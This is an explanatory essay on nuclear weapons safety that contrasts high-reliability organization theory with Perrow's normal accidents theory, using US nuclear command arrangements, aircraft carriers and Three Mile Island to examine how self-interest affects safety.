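# Self-interested operators and organizational politics in studies of nuclear weapons safety

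## How nuclear weapons are commanded and what can go wrong

Researchers who study nuclear weapons safety examine how governments and armed forces prevent nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or being used on unauthorized orders. Engineers study the weapons, while a smaller group of political scientists and sociologists studies the organizations that build, guard and would fire them. Since the 1980s, this smaller group has disagreed about whether any large organization can do these jobs safely for decades. Much of the disagreement concerns self-interest. An air force, a weapons laboratory or a missile crew has budgets, reputations or careers to protect, and these interests may conflict with the safety of the whole system.

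Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. Borrie observes in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that other nuclear states, including Britain, have been even more secretive about their safety records. The American arrangements are therefore the best place to start.

### From the president to the crew

Only the president may order the use of an American nuclear weapon. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Harry Truman introduced this practice at the end of the Second World War to limit his generals' freedom to act. The practice reflected, from the start, some distrust of the people who handle the weapons.

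The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes how a president would order a nuclear strike. If warning sensors detect an attack, the president holds an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assess the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks a plan or, if there is time, asks for a new one. The president then uses personal codes, reportedly printed on a card, to prove his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon. The order goes to those officers and to U.S. Strategic Command, which directs nuclear operations. No one else has to agree. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality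 to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the next step, in which Strategic Command's operations center sends coded orders, called emergency action messages, to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Airborne command posts can send them if an attack destroys the centers on the ground. The crews cannot act on their own authority. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook.

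Pairs of officers underground are the last link in the chain of command for the Air Force's Minuteman missiles. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a former launch officer's review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes how the system works. Five two-person crews share control of a squadron of fifty missiles. A single crew can "vote" to launch, which starts a timer of at least thirty minutes. If no other surviving crew vetoes the vote before the timer runs out, all fifty missiles launch. This allows one crew to retaliate after an attack has killed the other four, while still letting the other crews stop one that acts alone.

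A missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the first warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president may also wait, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air could survive a first strike. During the Cold War, the fear that an attack would kill the president before any order went out led presidents to delegate some launch authority. Blair reports that documents Schlosser obtained show successive presidents granting this authority, under certain conditions, to senior and even mid-grade generals and admirals.

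### Who holds the weapons and who writes the rules

Two departments share responsibility for U.S. nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has custody of a weapon for most of its life, meaning that it controls the weapon's movement and access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces describes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy. NNSA designs, builds and dismantles the warheads and carries them to and from the military. Both departments maintain the weapons. Military units look after those in their custody, while the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) makes NNSA responsible for the safety, security, reliability and performance of the stockpile.

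Responsibility is also divided within the military. The armed services recruit, train and equip the forces, and Strategic Command employs them. The Air Force supplies land-based missiles and bombers, and the Navy supplies submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on Strategic Command traces this arrangement to 1992. Before then, the Air Force's own Strategic Air Command, created in 1946, ran both the bombers and the land-based missiles, and its name recurs throughout the Cold War record. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on command and control cites an estimate of 250 separate communications systems spread across services, commands and Pentagon offices.

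Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021), a military service convenes a study group for each nuclear weapon system, with members from the other services, Strategic Command, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Department of Energy. The group observes operations and may recommend draft safety rules. The service develops the rules, an assistant secretary circulates them to the other interested parties, and an under secretary of defense approves them. Commanders then enforce them. A service may impose stricter limits on itself but may not change the approved rules alone. The best-known safety rule is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized.

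The services draft the rules for weapons that they themselves operate. They also inspect their own units, normally at least every two years, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees the inspections at some of them. The standard in the manual is maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", and a study group that finds a vulnerability may draft rules that let operations continue in spite of it. This is not scandalous, since a weapon that nobody could ever use would be very safe but would deter no one. But someone has to judge how much safety the operational requirements allow, and the service that operates the weapon makes the first draft of that judgment.

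### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use and never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one of these requirements can make the other harder to meet.

Engineering can resolve some of the conflict. According to the Department of Defense, a barrier in a modern American warhead keeps stray electricity, such as lightning, away from the parts that cause a detonation. Electricity can pass through the barrier only after two switches, called stronglinks, each receive their own complicated pattern of pulses. A person must enter the pattern for one, and the other typically responds to the weapon's flight path. The warhead also has weaklinks, components that it needs in order to detonate and that fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do. The designers must keep the probability of a premature nuclear detonation below one in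 a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each accident.

Those figures cover malfunctioning parts. They are calculated on the assumption that no arming signal reaches the weapon, so they exclude the risk that someone sends one on purpose. The safeguards against people are coded locks called permissive action links, screening of everyone who works near the weapons, and the two-person rule.

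In other cases, the two halves of the dilemma conflict. A less sensitive explosive makes an accidental explosion less likely, but it is heavier and bulkier, so some warheads do not use it. Blair describes a procedural example from the 1990s, when a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could seize the radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not add this delay for its Minuteman crews, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack while they waited. Both choices are defensible, but each carries a risk. Civilians and officers have often given priority to different halves of the dilemma.

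### Four kinds of failure

Writers on the subject sometimes group together events that have different causes and need different remedies. The examples below come from *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation | A weapon explodes though nobody meant it to | None has produced a nuclear explosion; in 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed |
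| Unauthorized use | Someone deliberately fires or detonates a weapon without a valid order | No known case; in 2010 a Wyoming launch center lost contact with fifty missiles for nearly an hour, which weakened the guard against such an attempt |
| False warning | The warning system reports an attack that is not happening | In 1979 a technician put a training tape into a live computer, which then showed a large-scale Soviet attack |
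| Near-miss | An event that could have led to a serious accident or to unauthorized use but did not | In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it |

False warning is on the list because it can lead to a launch that is fully authorized but mistaken. Unlike the other items, a near-miss is an outcome rather than a cause, so Goldsboro also counts as one, as do several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

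The significance of the near-misses is open to argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that only one or two things went wrong in most past incidents, whereas a disaster would have required several. It still infers danger from the number of incidents, because each failure removes a layer of protection that might be missing again during a crisis. In some cases there were few layers to begin with. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite that was working correctly registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Procedure required the officer on duty to report an attack, but he told his commanders, partly on instinct, that it was a false alarm.

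Near-misses can be read more reassuringly, as evidence that the safeguards held and as lessons in how to improve them, but only if information about them reaches people who can act on it. According to Blair, a document that Schlosser obtained lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including thirty-two serious accidents. Blair adds that the engineers responsible for weapon safety often lacked information they needed to make the weapons less dangerous. Secrecy explains some of this, but it is harder to establish whether self-interest explains more of it.

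### Interests, agents and goals

A parochial interest is something that benefits a person or unit, for instance in career, budget or autonomy, whether or not it serves the whole organization. Borrie writes that in the 1970s scientists at Sandia National Laboratory proposed additional safety measures for nuclear warheads, and that the Air Force resisted because it wanted to spend its budget on new weapons. Air Force officers could have cared about accidents and sincerely believed that the country needed new weapons more, and that belief would still have served the Air Force's interests. Parochial interest is therefore difficult to prove from the record, because the same decision usually has a respectable justification as well.

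Goal displacement occurs when people come to pursue a rule, a measure or a means instead of the purpose behind it. For example, a missile unit might drill for its inspection until a passing grade matters more than competence with the missiles. This does not require anyone to gain something the organization would begrudge them, and the unit may be doing exactly what its superiors reward.

Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent has interests or information that the principal does not fully share. Nuclear command is a chain of these relationships, in which the president is the principal of Strategic Command and Strategic Command is the principal of the crews. At each step, the principal sees less of the daily work than the agent who does it.

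In artificial intelligence research, a learned goal is an objective that an AI system's behavior serves as a result of training, whether or not its developers intended it. Misalignment is a conflict between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. An AI system has no career or budget to protect, and people disagree about how closely it resembles a military unit with its own agenda.

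Scholars of nuclear safety disagree about whether a theory may assume that the people and units inside the system share its safety goal. In a table that Borrie reproduces from *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, one school treats safety as an organization's priority objective, and the other treats it as one of several competing objectives. Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* (1995) lists the "parochial interests" of an organization's members among three conditions that severely limit safety, because they constrain what the organization learns from accidents and near-accidents. If he is right, a better design or a stricter rule will help only as far as the people who apply it want it to.

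## The case that well-run organizations can be trusted with hazardous technology

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, started the school that treats safety as an organization's priority objective. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which run a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. They held that some organizations fail far less often than their technology would suggest, and that researchers can find out how. This claim was more modest than it can sound, and La Porte complained in a 1994 reply to Sagan that he had been cast as a straw man.

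### How the group chose and studied its cases

Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that a series of disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, drew the group to the subject. The group looked for organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not. It chose the U.S. Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. An early article by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, lists the utility's management of its power grid instead of the nuclear plant. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations felt that they faced the same challenges.

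The researchers then spent long periods watching people work. According to Roberts, formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because researchers have to know something about an organization before they know what to ask. The group paid little attention to how the organizations had reached their current level of performance over many years. It also studied parts of larger organizations. Flight operations, for instance, are only one of a carrier's activities, and the carrier is only one part of the Navy.

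Rochlin later drew up criteria, which Roberts reproduces, for deciding which organizations belong in the category. Such an organization must operate safely or lose permission to operate, but it must also perform well enough to satisfy the public or its customers. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because it might not get another trial after the first error. If its safety or service declines, people notice and criticize the decline almost immediately. Most of these criteria describe the demands on an organization, and an organization can face those demands and still perform badly.

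### What the researchers saw

Rochlin and his co-authors considered flight operations at sea the most extreme of their cases. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and live bombs, and many of the people handling them are about twenty years old. Nobody on the ship knows every task a day's flying requires. Half the officers leave each year, almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, and the ship has to rebuild its routines roughly every eighteen months. The researchers nonetheless found that crews came close to meeting the Navy's goal of zero errors.

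Part of their explanation was leadership. La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), a central statement of the theory, described leaders who gave priority to both performance and safety, within organizations that agreed on those goals. On the carriers, this was visible in the "workup", the training before a deployment. Crews handled single aircraft for weeks before attempting denser traffic, and officers treated safety and reliability as fixed limits within which they tried to improve speed and capability. The researchers also followed a carrier whose workup the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money, so its crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew completed it, with some help from referees who adjusted the evaluation, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Leaders who put safety first therefore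 also need the time and money to do it.

A second explanation was redundancy, which La Porte and Consolini defined as the ability to carry out a task if the primary unit "fails or falters". On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft), and a senior officer oversees them. Roberts describes a "buddy system" in which one crew member watches another work. The carriers also had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice, so that losing one would not cut off a warning. Redundancy can fail if one cause disables several checks, or if the people responsible for the checks have their own reasons not to do them.

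The researchers were most surprised by how authority shifted between ranks. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and they had expected constant formal orders and salutes. But events on a flight deck can happen too quickly for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Elsewhere, too, superiors made the decisions in routine periods, but in emergencies the people with the relevant expertise made them, whatever their rank. Managers kept watching and stepped in only when they saw that something was about to go wrong. La Porte and Consolini described similar extra oversight by managers in air traffic control when traffic was heavy.

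Weick thought that culture could keep such decisions consistent when junior people make them. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), he drew on air traffic control and NASA to argue that, as technology becomes more complex, the people who run it must develop matching complexity through better communication and appropriate delegation. In his view, internalized values can coordinate people more effectively than explicit rules. A sailor who shares the captain's assumptions can act alone and still do roughly what the captain would have ordered. Stories help spread these assumptions. Rochlin and colleagues found that sailors who moved between ships carried lessons as "sea stories", which reached people faster than a revised manual might have.

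Constant training also made the high turnover less damaging than it appeared. The researchers compared the ship to one gigantic school. A typical lieutenant commander was learning his present job while training his juniors and preparing for his next post. New officers questioned established methods and experienced petty officers defended them, so the crew repeatedly scrutinized even standard procedures. The researchers thought a more stable workplace might have made people complacent. Written rules recorded past mistakes and prevented people from repeating them, but no manual explained how to make the whole ship work.

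Research at nuclear power plants complicates this account. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, compared how two plants managed scheduled outages, when crews refuel the reactor and do hundreds of repairs and tests. One plant prepared for eighteen months, froze its plan four months before the outage and discouraged late improvements, even good ones. Workers there could not change a procedure, but engineers were always nearby to do it for them. The other plant planned much less and let foremen rewrite procedures with their crews. A committee of senior managers reviewed the changes every morning and had to approve any that affected safety equipment before work continued. Workers followed the rules at both plants, and Bourrier judged both highly reliable. This is encouraging because there seems to be more than one way to build a reliable organization,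 but it also makes it harder to say which practices produce the reliability.

### How the theory deals with self-interest

The people in the Berkeley studies had ambitions. One carrier captain told the researchers that a hundred things outside his control could wreck his career. This worry gave him a personal reason to prevent accidents. The studies describe several ways organizations align their members' interests with safety, but seldom present them as answers to a problem of self-interest.

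Organizations can begin by choosing suitable people. Air traffic control and the electrical utilities selected people carefully and trained them for a long time before trusting them with the work. The Navy had a younger and less experienced crew, so it relied more on socialization. Sailors learned what their shipmates expected through uniforms, ranks, codes of conduct and a specialized language, and anyone who strayed too far from these norms soon became an outsider. Sailors who wanted the group's respect therefore had a reason to work safely.

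Rewards matter most for reporting errors. Someone who reports a mistake usually risks embarrassment, a superior's anger or a colleague's resentment. On the carriers, superiors might later criticize a sailor's decision to stop flight operations, but they did not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right. Even a sailor who cared only about promotion would then have good reason to speak up. Weick similarly recommended that organizations praise reliability, which is easy to overlook because days without accidents seem ordinary.

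Bourrier's fieldwork shows that self-interest can also support safety in less formal ways. At a French plant she had studied earlier, managers left gaps in the written procedures, and workers filled them with their own skill, partly to appear competent and to keep some autonomy and power. Despite these gaps, the plant had an impressive safety record. She had also seen French workers find ways around a slow approval process when it threatened their schedule. The second American plant approved changes quickly to remove that temptation. Even so, Bourrier thought that the Berkeley group had paid too little attention to workers' own strategies and interests. Her criticism seems right, because the group described organizations in which interests and safety were mostly aligned but explained less well how they became aligned or what might change that.

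Several conditions appear necessary for an organization to manage hazardous technology safely. Superiors must be able to reward caution without seriously harming their own interests. A captain loses little by suspending a training flight, but a commander who would fail an inspection or lose funding because of an honest report has a reason to discourage the next one. It also helps if operators share the danger. A crash on deck may kill the people who could have prevented it, whereas an official who cuts a safety budget is usually not there when an accident happens. Members must also absorb the right values, because socialization can make people loyal to their unit as easily as to its purpose.

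Even a strong culture may not last. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it. According to an article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003), the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to. By the article's account, the submarine went from high reliability to low reliability within hours.

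### Reliability, safety and the choice of cases

The engineer Nancy Leveson and three co-authors made a more basic criticism in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac et al., 2009). They argued that the Berkeley group had confused reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces chemicals without interruption while poisoning its neighbors is reliable but unsafe.

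Their clearest example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as engineers knew they would. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact. A workforce whose members all did their own jobs reliably could have made the same mistake.

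In the always/never dilemma of nuclear weapons, reliability means that the weapons always work when ordered, and safety means that they never detonate otherwise. Using one word for both hides the conflict between them.

Leveson and her co-authors also argued that the Berkeley group's cases were easier than they looked. The group had presented them as complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects the next because there is no slack. But air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when the ships could delay or divert flights. Letting a sailor stop a landing was also unusually safe, because there is little other traffic at sea and canceling a landing almost always leaves everyone safer. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing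 may come too close to an aircraft taking off.

The organizations also had unusual goals. According to Leveson and colleagues, a carrier's main aim in peacetime flying is to launch and land aircraft safely, so leaders can put safety first without giving up much. In wartime, the captain must also serve the wider military operation, and safety may no longer come first. The critics add that La Porte and Consolini had described organizations with stable processes and "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, conditions that most hazardous industries lack. And because the researchers had selected organizations for their good records, they could not show that the practices they observed had caused those records, since organizations with bad records might have had the same practices.

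Roberts concedes that in most of the field's research, cases are still chosen by their outcomes, and that the group may have solved the wrong problem by studying only parts of organizations. The rest of the criticism is easier to answer from the group's own work. Rochlin's criteria require high performance as well as safety, so they exclude a plant that is safe only because it never runs. The carriers also had conflicting goals in peacetime, as the shortened workup showed. In air traffic control, people created the slack in the system and have to maintain it against pressure for more flights. A defender of the theory can reasonably say that creating and protecting slack is what a well-run organization does.

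These replies establish that some organizations manage serious hazards well, but they are much weaker evidence that other organizations could copy them. For example, a missile crew cannot create more time between a warning and the arrival of an enemy warhead, however good its culture is.

The critics themselves identify one military success closer to nuclear weapons, the U.S. Navy's SUBSAFE program, which protects submarines from flooding through the hull and helps them recover if flooding occurs. In its first 45 years, the Navy lost no submarine in the program through a failure of hull integrity. Leveson and her co-authors consider it the only clear case they have found of an organization that gave safety total priority. They attribute this partly to its narrow purpose. A flooded submarine is a disaster for the mission as well as for the crew, so SUBSAFE rarely has to choose between the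 mission and safety.

### What the theory would predict for nuclear commands

On paper, nuclear units have many of the features the Berkeley group admired. The two-person rule resembles the carriers' buddy system, the services screen the people who work near weapons, and crews train constantly for a task they cannot learn by trial and error. Someone who accepted the theory would therefore expect very few serious accidents. There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, which is consistent with the theory but could also be due to luck.

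The theory's other implications are easier to test. If nuclear commands are high-reliability organizations, crews should report their own mistakes, and commanders should protect or even thank those who do. News of a near-miss at one base should reach the others and lead to changes that make the same failure less common. The services should also accept useful safety measures even when these cost money or reduce readiness.

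The theory should work better for some nuclear tasks than for others. When a crew is moving or storing a weapon, stopping work is usually the safe choice, and the most junior person present can be trusted to make it. During a crisis, a crew that delays a valid launch order may defeat the purpose of the force. Safety then conflicts with the mission, which seldom happened on the carriers in peacetime.

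Nuclear commands also fit one of Rochlin's criteria poorly. Travelers and reporters notice when air traffic control performs badly, but secrecy hides much of what happens at a missile base, so pressure to improve must come mostly from inside. That pressure depends on people reporting problems honestly when doing so may damage their careers. A short list of reported near-misses would offer little reassurance if crews had good reason to keep quiet.

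## The case that complex systems fail even when everyone tries to be safe

While the Berkeley group looked for organizations that had avoided disaster, the sociologist Charles Perrow started from the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident. According to a U.S. government abstract of his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he set out to write one. In the book, he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them.

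### How small failures combine

Perrow later condensed the theory into an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001). Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. These safeguards usually work. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that the designers didn't foresee and the operators weren't trained for. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if each failure quickly causes the next, the system may collapse before anyone understands what is wrong.

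Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident, and defined it as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (quoted in a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*). By "normal" he meant that the possibility is built into the system, even if the accident is very rare. He opened the book with an everyday example, summarized in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, in which someone misses a job interview after trouble with a coffee pot, keys locked indoors, a car with a dead generator and a bus strike. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, so none alone explains the missed interview.

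Two properties make such accidents possible. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that a system's parts affect one another in ways its operators neither planned nor readily understand. Complex systems tend to have components that serve several purposes, feedback loops, and instruments that show only indirectly what is happening. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from a late stage of production to warm an earlier one, so a failure in the late stage can disrupt the earlier one. An assembly line is more linear, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

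The other property is tight coupling, or the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, operators cannot delay the process, must follow the steps in a fixed order, and can use substitutes only if the designers provided them. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow put the two properties on a chart with four cells. These are some of his examples:

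| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

Normal accidents belong to the top right cell, which holds complex and tightly coupled technologies. Perrow included weapon systems among them. A dam can also fail catastrophically, but engineers can understand the failure even when they cannot stop it. Perrow called this a component failure accident, and he thought such accidents were far more common than normal ones and generally preventable. A technology can change cells over time, as air traffic control did when new separation rules and narrow routes loosened its coupling.

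### The contradiction over authority

Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite ways of running an organization. Tight coupling calls for central authority, because events move quickly through a fixed sequence and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. An operator who improvises may upset a part of the process they cannot see. Complexity calls for decentralized authority, because only the operators closest to a strange combination of small failures are likely to make sense of it, and they need the freedom to act on what they find. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to do both.

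The Berkeley researchers believed that aircraft carriers combined central control with local authority, for instance by letting any sailor on deck stop flight operations. At Three Mile Island, however, the reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat that the operators had to remove. Authority to halt the process would not have helped them, because they needed to work out what was wrong.

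Nuclear forces face a similar contradiction between strict obedience and individual judgment. Central control prevents a crew from launching on its own authority, but the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning in 1983 used his own judgment. A government that wants both has to decide in advance where each applies, and Perrow argues that nobody can foresee all the cases.

### Three Mile Island step by step

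*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) traces the accident to a faulty valve that let water into the condensate polisher, a unit that cleans the water used to make steam. The pumps that supplied this water stopped, and the plant lost its usual way of carrying heat from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so the water could not get through. Operators testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two out of position at times.

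As the reactor heated up, its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The same valve had failed at the plant before, and the owners had responded by installing an indicator in the control room. To save money, they installed one that showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The valve had received that signal, so the indicator showed it as closed.

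An emergency system then began forcing water into the reactor at high pressure. The operators' readings seemed to contradict each other. Pressure was falling in the reactor but rising in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and no instrument directly measured how much water covered the core. The operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the system. So they cut the emergency flow to about half, which deprived the core of the water it needed.

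Other clues were available, but the operators had little chance of recognizing them. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some. The computer's printout fell as much as an hour and a half behind. When the pressure in the reactor suddenly jumped, they blamed a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because several instruments were faulty. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what others had missed. More than half of the core melted, but Perrow's entry credits this insight with saving the rest.

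Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in the newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them separately.

The presidential commission blamed many people but called the operators' actions the major cause. Perrow disagreed, writing in the book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 blog post on the debate). Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees reactors, also attributed the human errors to poor equipment design, instructions and training. The best evidence for this view is what happened after the industry told operators to keep the emergency water flowing in such cases. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, with dangerous results, and experts moved the instructions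 back toward the old ones. Specialists with months to think could not settle on the right rule, so it is hard to call the operators careless for getting it wrong within minutes.

### The assumption about people

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) described a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures interact and cascade anyway. He had already written in the encyclopedia entry that the purest examples occur without pressure to produce and without serious mistakes by designers, managers or operators.

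Perrow claimed that such accidents could happen even if people in hazardous industries were selfless, which does not mean he thought they were. If everyone at a plant cared only about safety, valves would still stick, instruments would still give misleading readings, and these failures would sometimes combine. His pessimism is harder to answer because it does not depend on a conflict of interest, so a critic cannot dismiss it by promising to hire better people or reward them properly.

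Perrow deliberately left self-interest out of his explanation of why complex systems fail. His mentor was Philip Selznick, a sociologist who studied how organizations depart from their purposes, and Perrow criticized Selznick's school for paying too little attention to power. Perrow had spent years studying power in organizations when he turned to the Three Mile Island accident, but he recalled quickly deciding that "something other than power was at work" there.

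However, the accident only partly fits Perrow's later description. In the 2001 entry, he conceded that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Two weeks before the accident, workers had taken three backup pumps out of service and left them out, in violation of federal regulations. Perrow argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if everyone had tried to prevent one. That may be true, but the events at the plant cannot prove what would have happened if they had.

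Perrow's strict definition of a system accident also leaves his theory with few clear cases. A reviewer for *MIT Technology Review* (2000) wrote that four later disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly: the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl nuclear plant explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez. Perrow said none was truly a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He said the same of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, where the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

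Perrow's theory of normal accidents is difficult to test. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear power disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but Perrow himself said it was the wrong kind of accident to confirm the theory. A long period without a normal accident would not refute it either, because he held that such accidents are rare and that the nuclear industry had not been running long enough to have many. The theory is more useful for explaining how an accident can happen than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

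### Elites, production pressure and blame

Perrow's mechanism leaves out conflicting interests, but he wrote about them throughout the book. According to the 1985 review, he argued that formal risk assessment too often supports whatever elites in government and business already want to do. He also divided the people a technology puts at risk into operators, users, bystanders and future generations. From the first group to the last, the number of possible victims grows, and they receive less compensation for risks they often know nothing about. The people who decide to build a dangerous system therefore do not bear most of its danger.

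He also wrote about production pressure. He found that new safety devices in shipping had led owners to demand more speed and output, which used up the margin the devices were supposed to provide. He considered airlines unusually well placed to improve safety, since an airline loses business when its planes crash, but he thought competition pushed even airlines to treat safety as one more cost.

Owners also have an interest in how people explain an accident. In his 1981 article, Perrow wrote that they would most like to call it a freak event, for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they blame a single broken part or a careless operator, because they can repair the part or retrain the operator and keep the plant running. Admitting that the whole system was at fault would invite the public to ask whether it should exist. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, said that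 one valve had failed and that the operators had then ignored the correct procedure. Investigators can reinforce this habit of blaming operators, since they notice when an operator breaks a rule before an accident but seldom hear about the times when breaking it did no harm.

Perrow also described how an earlier warning was delayed. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced the same stuck valve and also cut the emergency water. Their reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and urged the company to warn its other customers. His memo went to the customer service division, which usually dealt with interruptions to service. Months later, a manager there told a colleague at the water cooler that there was no problem, without saying which problem he meant.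 The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the engineer wrote it.

Perrow largely accepted the manager's defense that the memo had been a low priority among many urgent ones. He did so even though this looks like a case of interests suppressing safety information, and even though he said that the industry's organizations normally have "an interest in minimizing the dangers". Utilities sent the government about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a good way of sorting them, so the important warning stood out only once people knew what it had warned about.

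In all these examples, interests affect which systems people build, how many small failures occur and what people learn afterward, but they do not explain how the failures combine. Perrow kept this distinction in the closing passage of his book's 1999 edition, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* reproduces. He wrote that "the problems are not with individual motives" but with technological and economic systems, and added that elites had built those systems and that people could change or abandon them.

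### Redesign or abandonment

Perrow doubted that more backups would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

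They nonetheless consider Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design or separate its parts. They do not have to foresee every accident to limit the harm, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. This is a strong objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable in a given industry, but a weaker one to Perrow's practical advice, since he too recommended simpler and looser designs where possible. He worried that such designs are often less efficient and that owners would not pay for them. Even when engineers can prevent an accident, interests heavily influence whether they are allowed to.

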